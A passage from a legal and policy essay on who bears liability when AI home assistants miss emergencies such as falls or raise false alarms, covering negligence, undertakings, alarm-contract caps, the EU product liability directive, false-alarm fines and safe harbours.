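One attraction of the proposal is that it relies on ordinary negligence, so a court need not first decide whether a chatbot is a defective product. Product law has its own "failure to warn" claim, which Courthouse News lists among the claims in another suit against OpenAI. That claim usually concerns warning users about a product's risks, whereas Lior's duty concerns warning someone about a dangerous person.

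Lior accepts that the duty has serious problems. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company's reviewers may have no clinical training. Violent talk is so common online that companies would make many mistaken reports, and often there is no named victim to warn. A broad duty could also push companies to search private conversations on the government's behalf, which might violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

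It could also reward companies for not monitoring for danger, since they can't be blamed for ignoring a flag that never existed. Lior replies that courts would probably reject wilful blindness as a defence when the dangers are well known. That is persuasive when a chatbot company switches off a working monitor to avoid lawsuits, but much less so when a company analyses sound on the device and deletes it within seconds, because the household has a good reason to want that.

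Lior also argues that a duty to warn fits software better than therapy because its users expect less confidentiality. This may be true of a chatbot, but people expect more privacy at home than almost anywhere else. A duty suited to flagged chats would therefore be a poor model for overheard speech.

### When a safety feature becomes a promise

The law on undertakings fits a missed fall better. Someone who offers a service they should recognise as necessary to protect another person must perform it with reasonable care. American courts generally impose liability if careless performance increased the risk of harm, or if someone was hurt because they or another person relied on the service.

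In 1983, New York's highest court applied this idea to an emergency call. Amalia DeLong phoned 911 about a burglar, and the operator told her that help would come right away but wrote down the wrong address. The police found nothing there, and the burglar killed her. In *De Long v. County of Erie*, the court upheld an award of $800,000 against the authorities, partly because she might have left the house or sought help elsewhere without that reassurance.

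The more a company promises, the more responsibility it takes on for a miss. If it advertises that its speaker will call for help after a fall, a daughter may stop phoning her father every evening. If the speaker then misses his fall, she can point to the calls she stopped making as evidence that she relied on the promise. She would have much less reason to rely on the same speaker if the company sold it for recipes and music, even if it could have recognised the fall.

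The company could also create an undertaking during an emergency. Suppose the assistant says "I'm getting help", so a neighbour goes home, but the call never goes through. The father is worse off than if the assistant had said nothing. An assistant should therefore say that help is coming only once someone has agreed to send it.

Warnings about a detector's limits reduce this liability because they make it less reasonable to rely on the detector. Apple, for example, warns owners that its watch cannot detect every fall. But a warning in the instructions may do little to reduce liability if the advertisement shows a grandmother being rescued after a fall. A guest will not have seen the warning or the advertisement.

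### Contracts that cap what alarm companies pay

Even when an alarm company has made a mistake, its contract often limits what it must pay. In *Spengler v. ADT Security Services* (2007), a woman pressed her medical alarm, ADT sent the ambulance to the wrong address, and she died. A federal appeals court, applying Michigan law, held that ADT's only duty came from its contract, which limited damages to $500. DeLong had signed no contract with 911, and DeLong's family won $800,000 after a similar mistake.

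Alarm companies defend these caps by saying that they charge a small monthly fee and can't insure everything in a customer's building. That is a good argument for jewellery, which the owner can insure more cheaply, but a weaker one when the alarm is meant to save a life.

Courts do reject the caps in some cases, particularly for *gross negligence*, which is carelessness close to recklessness. New York's highest court has drawn the line in several disputes:

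| Case | What allegedly went wrong | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) | A dispatcher misunderstood a call about a skyscraper's fire alarm and ignored its signals | The contract blocked claims of ordinary negligence, but a jury could consider gross negligence |
| *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993) | The company left a gallery's skylight unwired, and burglars came through it | Not gross negligence |
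| *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012) | Security companies knew for weeks or months that a bank's equipment was faulty and did nothing | Enough to allege gross negligence, although another contract term still protected ADT |

An assistant that misses one fall looks more like the unwired skylight, but a company would look more like those in the *Abacus* case if it updated its model, learned that the new version caught fewer falls and left it running. An update could realistically have this effect, since newer versions of Gemini did worse than older ones on some of the fall clips Junca and Junca tested.

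A contract also gives a company little protection against claims by people who never signed it. In *Scott & Fetzer v. Montgomery Ward* (1986), the Illinois Supreme Court let neighbouring tenants sue an alarm company after a fire spread from its customer's warehouse. A flatmate or guest might similarly not be bound by the liability cap that the speaker's owner accepted during set-up, though they would still have to show that the company owed them a duty.

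British consumers have more protection because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops traders from excluding or limiting liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's new product liability directive will soon let injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a speaker or a server. It also covers a digital service that the speaker needs to perform one of its functions.

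A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented it, how people could foreseeably use it, and what it may learn to do after the sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This factor could matter a great deal for a fall detector, but it applies much less clearly to a general-purpose smart speaker that sometimes detects falls.

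A failure is only one of the things a court must weigh. Nobody is entitled to expect a detector to catch every fall, and a court could decide that one with 95% sensitivity was safe enough even though it missed the fall in question. It would probably judge a company more harshly if it advertised "always there for you" and sold a detector that caught half of falls.

The directive also makes several common defences harder to use. A company can remain liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. Contracts can't exclude or limit this liability, so a $500 cap like ADT's would have no effect on such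 a claim.

The directive gives people more protection against a miss than against a false alarm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not an invasion of privacy by itself. If the assistant misses a stroke, the family may have a claim under the directive, but if it mistakenly sends a recording of their quarrel to a dispatcher, they will usually have to rely on data-protection law.

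### Fines, disclosure and good faith

Fines are the most direct penalty for a false alarm. If Seattle's $115 fee for false burglar alarms applied to home assistants, a company that sent help after all 53 false alarms in the earlier example would pay about $6,100 a year for one home, more than any ordinary subscription would cover.

Many cities fine the customer for a false alarm, but the customer can only stop using the alarm and can't improve its software. Sandy Springs, Georgia, fined alarm companies instead. The companies sued, arguing that the city was punishing them for their customers' mistakes, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2020. Fining the company makes even more sense for an always-listening assistant, because the company controls the model and the threshold for intervening.

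Someone an assistant wrongly reports to the police has weaker remedies. American law usually protects people from defamation claims if they reported a suspected crime in good faith, even if they were wrong. Every state also protects good-faith reports of suspected child abuse. In Europe, the GDPR lets people claim compensation for distress caused by unlawful use of their data, but they have to prove the distress.

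The Stored Communications Act, the main American statute on disclosing stored messages, also allows for honest mistakes. It generally forbids covered providers to disclose the contents of users' communications, but they may disclose them to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires them to do so without delay.

This exception allows disclosure but doesn't require it. It applies more clearly to a woman begging for help in the kitchen than to a man threatening to hurt his brother next week. It covers only disclosures to the government, so a company that wants to send a recording to the woman's sister needs another justification, such as consent.

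The Act may not cover AI assistants at all. In the December ruling on the Tumbler Ridge chats, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that it doesn't apply, companies could no longer cite it as a reason for keeping silent or rely on its emergency exception.

### How liability moves the threshold

A company that wants to minimise its own losses will calculate the threshold, F ÷ (F + M), using what it has to pay instead of the harm to everyone. In the earlier illustration, the best threshold for sending help without a check-in was 4.8%. Different liability rules would push a company away from that figure.

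| What the company pays for | Its loss from a false alarm | Its loss from a miss | Its best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full harm of both errors | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| All the harm of a miss but a twentieth of the harm of a false alarm | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25% |
| Seattle's fee for a false alarm and ADT's cap for a miss | $115 | $500 | 19% |

If the company is liable only for misses, the result is the one in the second row. In the example home, the company would do best to send an ambulance after nearly every alert, or about once a week, even though the average alert had about a 0.4% chance of being real. Broad good-faith protection has a similar effect because it reduces what the company pays for false alarms without reducing the harm to anyone else.

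The third row combines rules from different places, and it leaves out bad publicity, which might worry a company more than either payment. Still, it shows how a cap on liability for misses can make a company too reluctant to call for help. The company would not call at a 15% chance of danger, even though the people in the home would want help at 5%.

Even if liability leads companies to set the right threshold, it can discourage them from listening at all. Suppose a company is liable for misses only if its device was monitoring the room. In the example home, emergencies cause an average of 20 units of avoidable harm a year. A company whose assistant averts 19 of them pays for the remaining unit. A rival whose speaker has no safety features pays nothing, although the household suffers all 20.

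The first company might still make money if customers value the protection enough. But the more kinds of emergency its device could help with, the more misses it could be liable for, so it may prefer to detect smoke alarms but not quarrels or strokes.

### Rules that reward careful listening

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it follows a set procedure. California law protects therapists in this way if they make reasonable efforts to notify the potential victim and the police of a patient's threat. For an assistant that hears a fall, the procedure might be to ask twice whether the person is all right, ring their phone if they don't answer, and then call a contact or an ambulance. The household would know what to expect, and the company could budget for the procedure.

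But if the safe harbour protects companies only when their assistants call for help, companies will have them call whenever there is doubt. It should also protect a decision to stay silent when the evidence was weak, and require the company to keep a record of that evidence. Lawmakers would need to revise the procedure often, because a check that makes sense for today's models may soon needlessly delay help for an injured person.

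Courts could instead apply ordinary negligence to the assistant's whole policy rather than to each error. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This test is close to the threshold rule. But a court usually sees only the case that went badly. An assistant with a 4.8% threshold is right to ignore a sound with a 3% chance of danger, but someone will be hurt three times in 100.

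Jurors may find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge an earlier decision. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of participants thought a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. In another group, who were told that the flood had happened, more than half judged the city negligent for not paying for it.

A court judging the whole policy would ask how the assistant performed across all the homes it monitored, and whether a different threshold or a better detector would have reduced the total harm at a reasonable cost. A careful company monitoring 10,000 homes like the example with 95% sensitivity would still miss about 100 emergencies a year. It would owe nothing for those misses, so it would have little reason to stop monitoring.

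The families in those 100 cases would get nothing either. A no-fault fund, like insurance, could pay them without blaming anyone. Paying $10,000 for each missed emergency would add $100 a year to each home's subscription. Many households could afford that, though $10,000 would be a small sum for a death.

Either approach needs reliable error rates. If companies had to publish their assistants' sensitivity and false alarms per home per year, courts could compare assistants, insurers could charge companies with less accurate ones more, and a daughter could decide whether to keep phoning her father to check on him. Regulators can already act against some exaggerated claims. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of misleading customers about what its scanners could detect, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

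Companies would have reasons to understate their error rates. They could test in quiet homes, count a false alarm only when the assistant called 911, or leave out anyone who had switched the assistant off. Misses are especially easy to undercount, so an outside auditor could contact a random sample of households, including those that got no alerts, and ask whether anyone had needed help. The auditor should also ask people who cancelled their subscriptions, who may have left because of a missed emergency.
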